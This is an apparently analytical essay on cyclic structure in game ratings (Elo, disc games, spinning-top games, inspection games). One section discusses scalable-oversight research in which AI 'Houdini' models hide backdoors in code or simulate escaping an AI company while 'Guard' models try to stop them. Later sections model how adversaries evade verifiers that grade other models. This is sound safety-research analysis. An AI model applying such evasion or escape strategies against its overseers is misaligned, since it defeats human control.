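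The cyclic share also depends on the units. Suppose agent A beats B 88 per cent of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 98 per cent of the time. Then 5 per cent of the variation in win probability is cyclic. If we convert each probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the three values become 2, 2 and 4, and the cyclic part disappears.

### What a single rating assumes

The Elo system, devised for chess, relies on this conversion. It gives each player one number and predicts that i beats j with probability

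1 / (1 + 10^((r(j) − r(i)) / 400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Balduzzi and colleagues show that some set of ratings reproduces a table exactly if, and only if, the log-odds have no cyclic part. Otherwise, the fitted ratings reproduce only each player's total score. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, and Elo predicts an even contest between any two of them. Totals also depend on who is in the table. A player's rating rises if we add copies of an opponent it beats, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also warns.

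Balduzzi and colleagues propose extending Elo with a disc game. Each player gets a rating and a position in the plane, and the method adds the disc-game result to the difference in ratings. They tested it on eight Go programs, including three that form a cycle.

| Result | Observed | Elo | Extended rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with value network beats AlphaGo with policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
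| AlphaGo with policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo with value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended rating predicts all three correctly, but this is easier than it seems because it uses three numbers per player, 24 in all, to describe only 28 pairings.

Elo ratings also obscured a possible cycle among teams of simulated footballers. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A. Elo ranked B first and A fifth, and predicted that B would beat A 62 per cent of the time. The results contradict that prediction, because B won at most 40.3 per cent of its games against A. They are weaker evidence of a cycle, because each draw counts in favour of both teams,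 so if A and B drew often, B could have won more of their games than A did.

### Transitive but not additive

A game can fit Elo poorly without containing cycles. Bertrand and colleagues argue that real games can have a consistent ranking without the additive log-odds that Elo assumes. In one of their examples, player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, and player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. If the win probabilities are 55, 55 and 95 per cent, player 1 is favoured against everyone but averages only 1.10 points from one game against each opponent, while player 2 averages 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40. Elo ratings follow total scores, so player 2 gets the higher rating and Elo wrongly makes it the favourite against player 1. The Hodge decomposition also takes strength from averages, so it classes about a third of the variation in these win probabilities as cyclic, although there is no cycle. A defender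 would make the equivalent mistake by preparing for the attack with the best average when another attack does better against every serious defence.

Their remedy gives each player two numbers, a strength s and a consistency v, which is positive in a transitive game. The log-odds that i beats j are then

v(i) · v(j) · (s(i) − s(j)).

The stronger player is always the favourite, and a player with high consistency beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones more reliably. This is a disc game with all the players on one side of the centre. If the players surround the centre instead, the same pair of numbers describes a cycle. A sum of disc games, each with its own pair of numbers, can represent more complicated tables. Bertrand and colleagues prove that at most one of the disc games in such a sum is transitive.

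To test the method, they hid a fifth of the entries in each table and predicted them from the rest. On average across the games that Czarnecki and colleagues had collected, it predicted the hidden entries better than the extended Elo rating, with fewer parameters. On an artificial game built from equal parts of Elo and disc game, the mean squared error was 0.036 for Elo, 0.034 for one pair of numbers per player and 0.0025 for two pairs. On tables of random numbers, adding parameters made the predictions worse, which is a warning against inferring a cyclic component just from fitting a more flexible model.

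Bertrand and colleagues also analysed 4.7 million online chess games and 1.7 million games of StarCraft, a strategy video game. Among pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, all the consistencies were positive, and they conclude that chess is transitive. StarCraft looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. However, they call a game transitive if its largest disc component is transitive, so the smaller components could still contain cycles. Pairs who play each other 80 times are also an unusual sample, mostly of strong players. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* cites other work that finds violations of transitivity in human chess. The two results are compatible if the cycles are small or occur mainly among other players.

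### Rating overseers and the systems they oversee

Some forecasts about AI safety depend on the same assumption. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. It uses four games between a "Guard", which tries to maintain oversight, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it: the party game Mafia, a debate before a judge, hiding a backdoor in code, and a simulated escape from an AI company. Each language model has a separate rating for each role, and Elo's formula turns the difference between a Guard's rating and a Houdini's into a win probability.

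Two ratings allow for models that are better at deceiving than at detecting deception. But the formula makes the log-odds additive, with no interaction part. Under the formula, the same Houdini is therefore the most dangerous one for every Guard, which rules out loops.

Engels and colleagues use the ratings to forecast the success of chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step must succeed, so they multiply the steps' probabilities of success. For a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, they estimate a success rate of 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 for Mafia, 10.0 for backdoors and 9.4 for the simulated escape.

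An interaction part could change such forecasts considerably. Suppose the ratings predict that a Guard wins each of three steps with probability 80 per cent, which gives 51 per cent for the chain. If the interaction lowers the Guard's log-odds by 1 at each step, the chain succeeds only 21 per cent of the time. If it raises them by 1, the chain succeeds 77 per cent of the time. If each step is independently equally likely to go either way, the average is 43 per cent, so the forecast is too optimistic even though the interactions cancel out in log-odds. They may not cancel in practice, because an attacker who can choose between strategies will look for one to which the current overseer is especially vulnerable.

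The backdoor game probably has some interaction, though not of a kind that causes loops. A Houdini has to write a backdoor that works and then get it past the Guard. Engels and colleagues find that more capable models produce working backdoors more often, but that their working backdoors are no better at escaping detection. A Houdini's chance of winning is then roughly the probability that its backdoor works times the probability that the Guard misses it. This product is not additive in log-odds, because even against a Guard that misses every backdoor, a Houdini can't win more often than its backdoors work. But the ranking of Houdinis is the same against every Guard. Engels and colleagues also publish the win rates for every pair of models, so the additive formula can be checked against the full table. Their models only followed prompts, and attackers and overseers trained against each other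 might show more interaction.

### Cycles produced by chance

All these methods assume that we know the true win rates. In practice we estimate them from a limited number of matches, and chance alone can create cycles. If three equally good agents play one match per pair, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. Chance cycles remain common even when the agents differ in strength. Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C equally often, and A beats C 69 per cent of the time, as Elo predicts. One match per pair produces an apparent cycle 22 per cent of the time. If we play eleven matches per pair and count who won the majority, we still see a cycle 10 per cent of the time. It takes about a hundred matches per pair to bring this below one in a thousand.

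Researchers disagree about how to interpret the cyclic part of real data. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) treats it as mainly noise and outliers, while Jiang and colleagues say it may be an inherent feature of the data. Random error does tend to fall into the cyclic part. With 30 agents there are 435 results, which split into 29 independent numbers for the strength part and 406 for the cyclic part, so about 93 per cent of the random error falls into the cyclic part. In a ten-by-ten table of attacks and defences, the share is 82 per cent.

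*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) shows that with m matches per pair and many agents, the average squared remainder approaches the true cyclic part plus σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single match. For wins and losses between equal opponents, σ² is 0.25, so ten matches per pair leave a typical remainder of 16 percentage points even if the game has no cyclic part. An estimate of the cyclic share should therefore first subtract σ²/m from the average squared remainder. This correction requires repeated matches, because if each pair has met only once, noise and cycles are indistinguishable unless we can assume that some of the agents are free of cycles.

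A classical test, published by Kendall and Smith in 1940, checks whether more triples form a cycle than chance would produce. It is weak because it uses only who won each pairing, not by how much. Singh and Davidov instead add up the squared remainders, weighted by the number of matches, and compare the total with what noise alone would give. In a simulation with 30 agents, ten matches per pair and two overlapping cyclic triples, the Kendall and Smith test detected the cycles 8 per cent of the time, and Singh and Davidov's test detected them 82 per cent of the time.

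The test works only if the results close a loop. If each new agent plays only its predecessor, a set of strengths can fit the results perfectly, leaving a remainder of zero however cyclic the game is. The same happens in adversarial training when developers record only how each new attack does against the current defence and how each new defence does against the current attack. These records never fill all four cells of a two-by-two block of attacks and defences, so they contain no loop.

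Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine seasons of American professional basketball and rejected the purely additive model in every season, usually with very small p-values. This does not establish that the teams have stable cycles. Injuries and trades change a team's strength during a season, and changing strengths can violate the additive model without any structural cyclicality, as they note in their 2024 paper. Even when strengths are constant, rejecting the model shows only that there is an interaction part, and the nested table above would fail the test too.

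For a table of attacks and defences, a reasonable procedure has two stages. The first is to run many trials in each cell, fit an additive model to the log-odds, and simulate many tables from that model with the same number of trials per cell. If the real table has a larger interaction part than nearly all the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The second stage tests for a loop. We pick the most convincing matching-pennies block and run new trials in its four cells, because even a ten-by-ten table has so many blocks that the best one will look strong partly by chance. All four improving replies must appear again in the new data. With 100 trials per cell and success rates near 50 per cent, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the test should detect gaps of 20 points but will not detect gaps of 5. Such trials compare fixed attacks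 and defences, so they do not show how much the table would change if somebody trained the same strategies again.

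## Do real games look like spinning tops?

The cyclic share of a table does not show whether its cycles occur among weak strategies, among strong ones, or at every level. Czarnecki and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed that in the games people enjoy, most of the cycles occur among strategies of medium strength.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" bases its argument on what keeps people playing. Players want practice to improve their results, so better players must beat worse ones fairly reliably. They also want a choice of styles, such as the different openings in chess and Go, each of which does well against some styles and badly against others. A game's payoffs therefore need a large strength part to reward practice and a cyclic part to support different styles.

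Czarnecki and colleagues expect style to matter less as players improve, until results at the highest level depend mostly on skill. Variety should shrink at the bottom too, because few strategies are bad enough to lose to everything. If we plot strength vertically and the number of mutually cyclic strategies at each level horizontally, we get a spinning top, with a wide middle and two narrow ends. They call a game with this shape a Game of Skill, and use the width of the shape to reason about how many past opponents a learner must train against.

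If attacker–defender games were shaped like spinning tops, cycles would mainly affect weak attackers and defenders, and would become rarer as both sides improved.

### Why long cycles must exist

Suppose three chess players agree to act as rock, paper and scissors. Rock always opens with the a-pawn, paper with the b-pawn and scissors with the c-pawn. Once both players have moved, each knows who the other is, and the one who would lose at rock-paper-scissors resigns. These three strategies form a cycle, although none of them involves any skill at chess.

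Czarnecki and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. A game is n-bit communicative if each player can send the other n bits of information through its choice of moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. With n bits, a player can identify itself as any one of 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down to a whole number). They show that some set of strategies in the game exactly reproduces any table of wins, draws and losses between that many strategies, as long as the result for i against j is the reverse of the result for j against i. Each strategy begins by sending its own number and reading the opponent's. Both players then look up the entry for that pair and steer the game to that result.

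A cycle runs through all 2ⁿ strategies if each one beats every lower-numbered strategy, except that the last loses to the first. Each strategy then beats the one before it, and the first beats the last.

For small games, an algorithm that works backwards from the final positions can calculate n. Tic-tac-toe is 5.58-bit communicative, so it contains every possible table of 47 strategies. For Go, Czarnecki and colleagues divide the board into two halves of 180 points each, leaving the centre point empty. Each player fills one half in any order, and the 180! possible orders are enough to send about 1,094 bits. After 360 moves the board always looks the same, and Black either resigns or wins by taking the centre. Go is therefore at least 1,000-bit communicative and contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In video games such as StarCraft, players who can make 60 tiny movements a second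 could exchange 36,000 bits in ten minutes.

These cycles work only if the losing side cooperates. Czarnecki and colleagues concede that the strategies are very weak and that people are unlikely to play them. They place the strategies in the thick part of the top because the strategies aim neither to win nor to lose. They also say that the theorem does not prove the hypothesis. The construction works for every table, including one with a perfect ranking, so Go also contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies in strict order of strength.

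The theorem gives only a lower bound on the length of cycles, and sometimes a poor one. For example, rock-paper-scissors is 0-bit communicative because a single move settles the result, yet it is entirely cyclic. A second piece of evidence relies on this bound. Czarnecki and colleagues considered tic-tac-toe players who search a fixed number of moves ahead, and found that the guaranteed cycle length falls rapidly as the search gets deeper. Their calculation covers all the strategies of each kind rather than a sample, but a smaller guaranteed minimum does not necessarily mean fewer cycles.

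### Sorting strategies into clusters

Looking for the shape in a table of results requires a measure of its width at each level of strength. In the simplest case, the strategies fall into layers, and every member of a layer beats every member of the layers below. A spinning top would have layers that first grow and then shrink. Real games are rarely so tidy, because a strong player may lose to a weaker one with an awkward style. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore use a looser method called Nash clustering, which works as follows:

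1. Find an equilibrium mixture for the whole table.
2. Put every strategy that the mixture uses into the first cluster.
3. Remove those strategies, find an equilibrium for the rest, and put the strategies it uses into the next cluster.
4. Repeat until no strategies remain.

If a table has several equilibria, the method takes the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly, so the clusters are always unique.

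Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and a fourth strategy, D, beats A but loses to B and C. An equal mixture of A, B and C is the equilibrium, since D wins only a third of its games against that mixture. The first cluster is therefore A, B and C, and the second, lower cluster contains only D, even though D beats A.

An earlier cluster as a whole is guaranteed to at least break even against any later one, provided each side can freely mix the strategies in its own cluster. This is because the mixture that defines the earlier cluster is an equilibrium of a table that includes all the later strategies, so none of them can beat it on average.

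A cluster's place in the order indicates its strength, and its size indicates the width of the spinning top at that level. Size can mislead when many games end in draws. Perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw with each other, so the most even equilibrium uses all of them, and they form one large cluster with no cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of equilibrium can make the upper end look wider than necessary. As a second measure, they count the three-strategy cycles that pass through each strategy.

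### What the sampled games looked like

Even tic-tac-toe has about 10⁵⁶⁷ strategies that behave differently, so nobody can fill in the whole table. Czarnecki and colleagues instead sampled strategies for eight board games: Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, tic-tac-toe where completing a line loses, Hex on a small board, and Go and Quoridor on two small board sizes each.

For each game, Czarnecki and colleagues created 2,000 computer players. Most searched up to nine moves ahead. If the game went deeper than their search, they either moved at random or treated the position as equal. Others chose moves by simulating 10, 100 or 1,000 continuations. Each setting had 50 versions with different random seeds, which made them play differently. To fill the lower half of the spinning top, 900 of the 2,000 players tried to lose. Each pair played twice, and each player went first once. The researchers then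 removed players whose results were identical to another's, which left an average of about 1,000 players per game.

All eight games showed the predicted shape, with the largest clusters at medium strength. On the 3×3 Go board, even the strongest clusters contained more than one player, so some variety of style still mattered at that level.

Several artificial games did not look like spinning tops. When a single Elo rating determines every result, each player beats everyone below it, so every cluster has one member and the shape is a thin line. The disc game's payoffs are purely cyclic, so there is no progress to measure. In Blotto, two players secretly distribute a fixed number of units over several fields, and whoever has more units on a field wins it. With ten units and five fields, the clusters kept growing as the strategies got stronger.

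A small version with five units and three fields shows why.

| Allocation | Loses to |
|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 2 |
| 0, 3, 2 | 2, 0, 3 |
| 2, 0, 3 | 3, 2, 0 |

All three rows are the same plan with the fields in a different order, and each loses two fields to the next. The fields are interchangeable, so no order is better than the others. A good player has to randomise over the orders, and Czarnecki and colleagues find that stronger play requires mixing more strategies. Kuhn poker, a three-card poker game, showed a similar pattern.

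Czarnecki and colleagues explain this contrast by distinguishing games that people play for enjoyment from games that theorists invented. The results fit a distinction between games with and without hidden information equally well. Like chess, all eight board games have a pure equilibrium, because the players take turns and see every move. A player who uses the equilibrium strategy in both roles never has a losing total over the two games, so at least one strategy at the top is unbeatable. Blotto hides each player's allocation and Kuhn poker hides each player's card, so neither game has this guarantee. Kuhn poker is also a simplified form of poker, which many people play for pleasure. Attackers and defenders often choose without seeing each other's choices, so the second distinction may matter more for them.

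### Does the shape come from the games or from the sample?

The choice of players in these experiments could by itself produce a narrow top. Much of the variety comes from random seeds, which matter less as the search gets deeper. A nine-move search in tic-tac-toe reaches the end of the game, so changing the seed will often leave the player's moves unchanged. Removing duplicates then leaves few strong players, while shallow searches with different seeds remain distinct. Part of the narrowing may be real, because strong play often leaves fewer acceptable moves. But the experiment can't show how much is real and how much comes from a method that generates less variety among strong players.

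A random model from the same paper makes the problem clearer. Czarnecki and colleagues gave each of 1,000 imaginary strategies a strength drawn from a normal distribution, and added an independent random term to the result of each pairing. The payoff of strategy i against j is

S(i) − S(j) + [W(i, j) − W(j, i)] / 2,

where S is the strength and the W terms are random. This game has no styles, and its random part is just as large among strong strategies as among average ones. It still produces a spinning top.

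The reason is that most of the strategies have middling strength. A Nash cluster can only contain strategies of fairly similar strength, because a large enough advantage in S outweighs the random terms. Out of 1,000 strategies, about 80 lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of the average, and about 11 lie within a tenth of the point two standard deviations above it, so there are more chances for cycles to form near the average. Czarnecki and colleagues present this game as a possible model of Games of Skill, but it also shows that a top can appear even when the interaction between strategies does not weaken with strength, and adding more strong strategies would then widen its upper end.

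A related comparison supports this. Czarnecki and colleagues spread strengths evenly between 0 and 2,000 Elo points and added noise to the results. The resulting clusters grew with strength, and they listed these noisy Elo games as not being Games of Skill. But the two models also convert strength into payoffs differently, so the distribution of strengths may not be the only cause.

For their ninth game, StarCraft II, they used the results of about 900 agents from the training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, instead of sampling players themselves. The table of results shows both halves of the spinning top, although we would expect only the upper half because none of these agents tried to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues explain that AlphaStar trained later agents to beat all the earlier ones, while the earlier ones never trained against their successors. The first agents therefore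 lost to almost everyone, as agents designed to lose would. The cycles appeared later, when AlphaStar added agents that specialised in exploiting others. Czarnecki and colleagues conclude that the table describes AlphaStar's training process, and not necessarily StarCraft itself.

In *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) drew a graph of each game, with arrows from each strategy towards the ones players would prefer. They calculated statistics for each graph, such as the number of three-strategy cycles, and plotted games with similar statistics close together. Hex, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four formed one group, but this does not independently confirm the hypothesis, because Omidshafiei and colleagues used the same method to sample the players.

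The AlphaStar table, the random model and a noisy Elo game formed another group, in which the number of cycles correlated strongly with strength, unlike in Hex. A symmetrical top would show little correlation, because cycles would become more common up to the middle and rarer above it. Omidshafiei and colleagues describe all three games as Games of Skill, although the paper that proposed the hypothesis excludes noisy Elo games. Three researchers worked on both papers, so the disagreement suggests that the category has no sharp boundary. Czarnecki and colleagues fitted a skewed bell curve to the cluster sizes, but did not turn the quality of the fit into a measure of how well a game matches the hypothesis, leaving that to future work.

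The analysis by Omidshafiei and colleagues also shows how much the choice of players can matter within one game. Seven versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo formed no cycles, while a broad sample of players on a 3×3 board was strongly cyclic, and a reasonably strong player took part in the cycles. The two cases differ greatly in their players as well as their boards. DeepMind built the versions of AlphaGo to win, whereas the sample was meant to cover many levels and styles. Two of the AlphaGo versions form the cycle with Zen described earlier, so adding a single outside opponent can reveal a cycle that doesn't appear among similar programs.

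*Disc Game Dynamics* (2025), a more recent paper on the geometry of cyclic games, calls a population of players perfectly cyclic if every member breaks even on average against a random opponent. Rock, paper and scissors satisfy this definition, but not if we add a second copy of rock.

### Human chess and Xiangqi

Using records of human games avoids an artificial choice of players. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, collected more than a billion games from two websites, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. They doubted that results from search programs would apply to people, because earlier research had found that a chess program with limited search depth imitates weak human players poorly.

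For Lichess, they sampled 120,000 games from each month. They grouped players into narrow bands of Elo ratings, treated each band as one strategy, and averaged the results between each pair of bands with each colour. When a pairing had no games, they used the result the Elo formula predicts.

The largest clusters and the most three-band cycles occurred between about 1300 and 1700 points. This was true in every year from 2013 to 2020 and on the second website in 2019. Most players also have ratings in this range, and many complain of getting stuck there. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the cycles may explain why players get stuck, because a player has to learn to beat many styles before moving up.

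However, the players in one rating band have many different styles, and averaging their results hides any cycles among them. A cycle between bands would mean that 1500-rated players as a group beat the 1490s, the 1490s beat the 1480s, and the 1480s beat the 1500s. Differences in style could produce such a cycle only if style varied systematically with rating, and sampling error is a simpler explanation.

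If one band is ten points above another, the Elo formula predicts that it will score 51.4 per cent. The standard error is as large as this 1.4-percentage-point advantage even after about 1,200 games, so many neighbouring bands could appear in the wrong order by chance. At the extremes, where there are few players, more of the entries are likely to come from the Elo formula, which cannot produce cycles. These two effects could create a bulge in the middle even if chess were perfectly transitive. A simulation based on the Elo formula, with the gaps filled in the same way, would show how large this artificial bulge is, but Sanjaya and colleagues do not report one.

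The difference between bands and individuals may also explain why Bertrand and colleagues, who compared individual players, classified chess as transitive.

The evidence for Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, is thinner. In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to just over 10,000 human games from the website PlayOK. They too found the largest clusters at middling ratings, and the most cycles among bands that win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. But even 50 bands would make 1,225 pairings, with an average of about eight games each, so chance could easily decide which of two similar bands comes out ahead.

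Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three agents from successive stages of training. As printed, black beats red 62 per cent of the time, red beats blue 54 per cent of the time, and red beats black 63 per cent of the time. The last figure contradicts the first, but the results would form a cycle if it was meant to be blue's win rate against black. Each pair played at least 100 games. With 100 games the standard error is 5 percentage points, so 54 per cent is not clearly different from an even contest.

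The human data therefore fit a spinning top, but they do not clearly distinguish that shape from sampling error. The sampled board games provide stronger evidence that many cycles occur at middling strength, because Czarnecki and colleagues compared fixed players directly. The evidence from these games that cycles disappear among strong players is weaker, because the sampling method also reduces variety there.

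### Should attackers and defenders have the same shape?

Researchers have already applied the spinning-top idea to attacks on language models, but the original argument does not necessarily apply there. That argument depends on what people enjoy, because players would abandon a board game without progress or variety, so the games that survive are likely to have both. Attackers and defenders cannot choose their game this way. A network administrator has to deal with intruders even if the contest has no satisfying path from beginner to expert.

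The theorem about long cycles does not help much either. Its proof would also work for attackers and defenders who can exchange enough information before the result is settled, but only if the side meant to lose cooperates. An attacker who wants to break in would not give up just because they recognised a particular defence.

The wide middle of the spinning top carries over to attacker–defender games much more easily than the narrow upper end. Attackers can specialise, defenders have limited resources, and many attacks of similar strength may beat different defences. A narrow upper end requires defences that hold against nearly every attack. A dominant attack could also prevent loops, but that would be bad for the defender. Long random passwords come close to such a defence against guessing, because every feasible list of guesses will almost certainly fail. Guarding several interchangeable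 targets with too few guards is more like Blotto, in which stronger play requires more randomisation.

Suppose an attacker chooses one of ten sites, and the attack fails only if the defender is guarding that site.

| Sites guarded | Possible arrangements | Success against a random arrangement | Success against a known arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 252 | 50% | 100% |
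| 9 | 10 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

The distribution of possible arrangements is shaped like a spinning top, with one arrangement for no guards, 252 for five and one for ten. But this shape is a poor guide to how much a defender loses by using a fixed arrangement. With nine guards, a defender who randomises limits the attacker to a 10 per cent success rate, while one who uses a fixed arrangement loses every time once the attacker finds the gap. The fixed arrangement's exploitability is therefore 90 percentage points, compared with 50 for five guards. Moving a guard to close the gap opens another, so the two sides can keep adjusting indefinitely. A defender who can afford a tenth guard can close every gap.

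The defender must also be able to find a universal defence. In small board games, a deep enough search can find perfect play. Attackers and defenders who train against each other have no comparable method, and if they alternate best responses, they can keep cycling even when the table contains a saddle point. More training also adds new strategies near the upper end. If these strategies beat different opponents, the upper end could widen as both sides improve, as it would in the random model.

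A test of the hypothesis for attackers and defenders would also need to treat the two roles separately. The tables of Czarnecki and colleagues compare players who combine both roles, and a loop among such players does not establish a loop between attacks and defences. A more direct test would take strong attacks and defences from many independent training runs, play every attack against every defence, and check whether the matching-pennies blocks become rarer as both sides get stronger.

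## What makes a verifier's game against an adversary cyclic?

A verifier defends by checking, as when an auditor reads a company's accounts or one language model grades another's solution to a maths problem. The adversary wants something false or forbidden to pass the check. Small models of this game show how it can become cyclic and what would stop the cycle.

### Too few checks

Suppose a company keeps three sets of accounts and falsifies one of them, and the auditor has time to read only one set. The table shows whether the fraud succeeds.

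| | Read A | Read B | Read C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsify A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Falsify B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Falsify C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the auditor always reads the accounts that contained the last fraud, the company moves the next fraud elsewhere, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. Any two sets of accounts, with the two audits that read them, form a matching-pennies game, in which the auditor wins if the audit matches the location of the fraud and the company wins otherwise. All rows of the payoff table have the same average, and so do all columns, so the payoffs vary only through the interaction between the two players' choices.

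An auditor who picks a set at random catches a third of the frauds. No audit plan can guarantee more, because a company that also picks at random escapes any audit two times in three. The same reasoning applies when a verifier inspects k of n places and the adversary cheats in one. If the verifier picks its k places at random, it catches the cheat with probability k/n, wherever the cheat occurs. If the adversary picks its place at random, it is caught with probability k/n, whichever k places the verifier inspects. The ten guarded sites described earlier are the case n = 10. As in that case, the loop disappears only when k = n, meaning the verifier inspects every place.

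The loop survives if some places matter more than others, though randomising may then gain very little. Suppose a fraud in A is worth 10 to the company and a fraud in B or C is worth 1. An auditor who always reads A limits the company's gain to 1. The best mixture, reading A about 90 per cent of the time and B and C about 5 per cent each, limits it to 0.95. But if the auditor chases the last fraud from A to B, the company can gain 10 from a fraud in A. Following the latest fraud is therefore a far worse mistake in this game than failing to randomise, which adds only about 0.05 to the company's gain.

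Verifiers often spread their checks over time, which lets the adversary watch them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has m inspections to use over n periods. In each period, the inspector chooses whether to inspect and the other party chooses whether to cheat, and the game ends if an inspection coincides with cheating. As long as the inspector has some inspections left, but fewer than the remaining periods, each period is a two-by-two game with circular preferences, because the inspector wants to inspect only if the other party cheats, and the other party wants to cheat only if there is no inspection.

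If the adversary plans one violation, and being caught is no worse than staying honest, von Stengel's formulas limit its chance of success to 1 − m/n, the same as in the audit. Watching the inspector doesn't help the adversary in this case, but it does help if the penalty for being caught is as large as the gain from a successful violation. With one inspection in three periods, an adversary who cannot see the inspections then gains ⅓ on average, while one who can see them gains ½, because it can wait for the inspection and then cheat safely. A watched inspector does best to inspect in the first period with probability ¼ instead of ⅓. Von Stengel also shows that the best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the adversary intends or what each is worth, so the inspector can use them without knowing which violations it has missed.

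### Checks that cost money

A verifier able to check everything may still choose not to, because checks cost money. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, models this with ticket inspection on public transport in Munich. The table below shows the model's payoffs for a fare f of €3, a fine b of €60 and a cost e of €1.50 per passenger checked. Each cell gives the operator's payoff first, then the passenger's.

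| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 1.50, −3 | 58.50, −60 |
| No check | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

When passengers pay, the operator saves €1.50 per passenger by not checking. Without checks, a passenger saves €3 by dodging the fare. When passengers dodge, the operator gains €58.50 per passenger by checking. With checks, a passenger saves €57 by paying. These four steps lead back to the start, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

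In the mixed equilibrium, the operator checks just often enough to make the expected fine equal to the fare, so the chance of a check is f/b, or 5 per cent. Passengers dodge just often enough for the fines to cover the cost of checking, so the chance of dodging is e/b, or 2.5 per cent. Raising the fare therefore leads to more checks but leaves the proportion of dodgers unchanged. If checks were free, the operator would never gain by stopping them, and the loop would disappear.

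Avenhaus reports that Munich's actual figures roughly matched the predicted checking rate of f/b. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, whereas in equilibrium they should cover all of it. Avenhaus suggests that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors in time to avoid them, and that the inspectors took too little account of differences in when and how often people travelled. An operator can therefore check the right proportion of passengers and still miss many dodgers if the dodgers can predict the checks.

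### Checks that raise false alarms

If false alarms (rejections of honest cases) carried no penalty, a verifier could defend against every cheat by rejecting everything. To see how false alarms change the game, suppose an adversary can cheat in two styles, A and B, and the verifier can reject either style or everything. The verifier loses 1 if it lets a cheat through. It loses 0.1 if it rejects one style, because that also turns away some honest cases, and R if it rejects everything. The entries are the verifier's total loss.

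| | Reject style A | Reject style B | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat in style A | 0.1 | 1.1 | R |
| Cheat in style B | 1.1 | 0.1 | R |

(The adversary doesn't care about honest cases. But their cost is the same for every entry in a column, so it doesn't affect which attack the adversary prefers, and we can still treat the game as zero-sum.)

If R is below 0.1, rejecting everything is the best response to both styles, and the cycle ends. If R is above 0.6, the verifier does better by choosing at random between the first two rules, for an average loss of 0.6. Between these values, for example at R = 0.3, a verifier that prepared for both styles at once would reject everything. This is its equilibrium strategy, because it guarantees a loss of 0.3 whatever the adversary does. But rejecting everything is never the best response to a single style of cheating, because the rule that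 matches it loses only 0.1. A verifier that responds only to the latest cheat therefore switches between the first two rules forever, and loses 1.1 every time the adversary changes style.

False alarms can also create a loop when inspections are free. In a second model by Avenhaus, an inspector checks whether a state complies with an arms-control treaty. Without false alarms, the inspector never gains by stopping, and the state complies if the chance of detection is high enough. With false alarms, which leave both sides worse off, an inspector who faces a compliant state would rather stop inspecting. The state can then violate the treaty safely, which leads to the same four-step loop as on the trains.

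In the mixed equilibrium, the odds of a violation equal the inspector's expected loss from false alarms when inspecting a compliant state, divided by its expected gain from inspecting a violator. Suppose the inspector's gain from detecting a violation is ten times its loss from a false alarm, and inspections detect 80 per cent of violations. The state then violates the treaty 0.6 per cent of the time if 5 per cent of inspections of compliant states raise a false alarm, and 2.4 per cent of the time if 20 per cent do.

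The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* questions zero-sum models of inspection on these grounds, because both sides want to avoid false alarms.

### Learning one check at the expense of another

A verifier that learns its checks from examples can lose an old check while learning a new one. Suppose a small model grades maths solutions, and an adversary can hide either an arithmetic slip or a misreading of the question in them. After training on slips, the model catches 90 per cent of slips and 40 per cent of misreadings. After training on misreadings, it catches 50 per cent of slips and 80 per cent of misreadings. The adversary uses misreadings against the first version and slips against the second, and the trainer responds by switching back and forth between the two kinds of training.

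The loop depends on the verifier losing its old skill. If it had still detected 90 per cent of slips after training on misreadings, the second version would be at least as good as the first against both errors, and nobody would have a reason to return to the first. To find this kind of loop in practice, we would have to retest old attacks on later verifiers.

### What stops the loop

One remedy is a check that no false claim can pass (soundness) and that every true claim can pass with the right evidence (completeness). If such a check takes no more resources than weaker ones, the verifier never gains by switching to another, and an adversary cannot improve its chances against it. The resource condition is essential. Checking every ticket is sound and complete, but it costs more than checking only some, so the Munich operator would abandon it as soon as everybody paid.

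The verifier can sometimes reduce the work a sound check takes by shifting the burden of proof to the adversary. An auditor who can read only one page has little chance of finding a forged invoice among thousands, but can easily confirm that a particular invoice exists if the company has to say which page it is on.

Loops also disappear when capabilities are nested, for instance if each stronger verifier catches every cheat that weaker ones catch.

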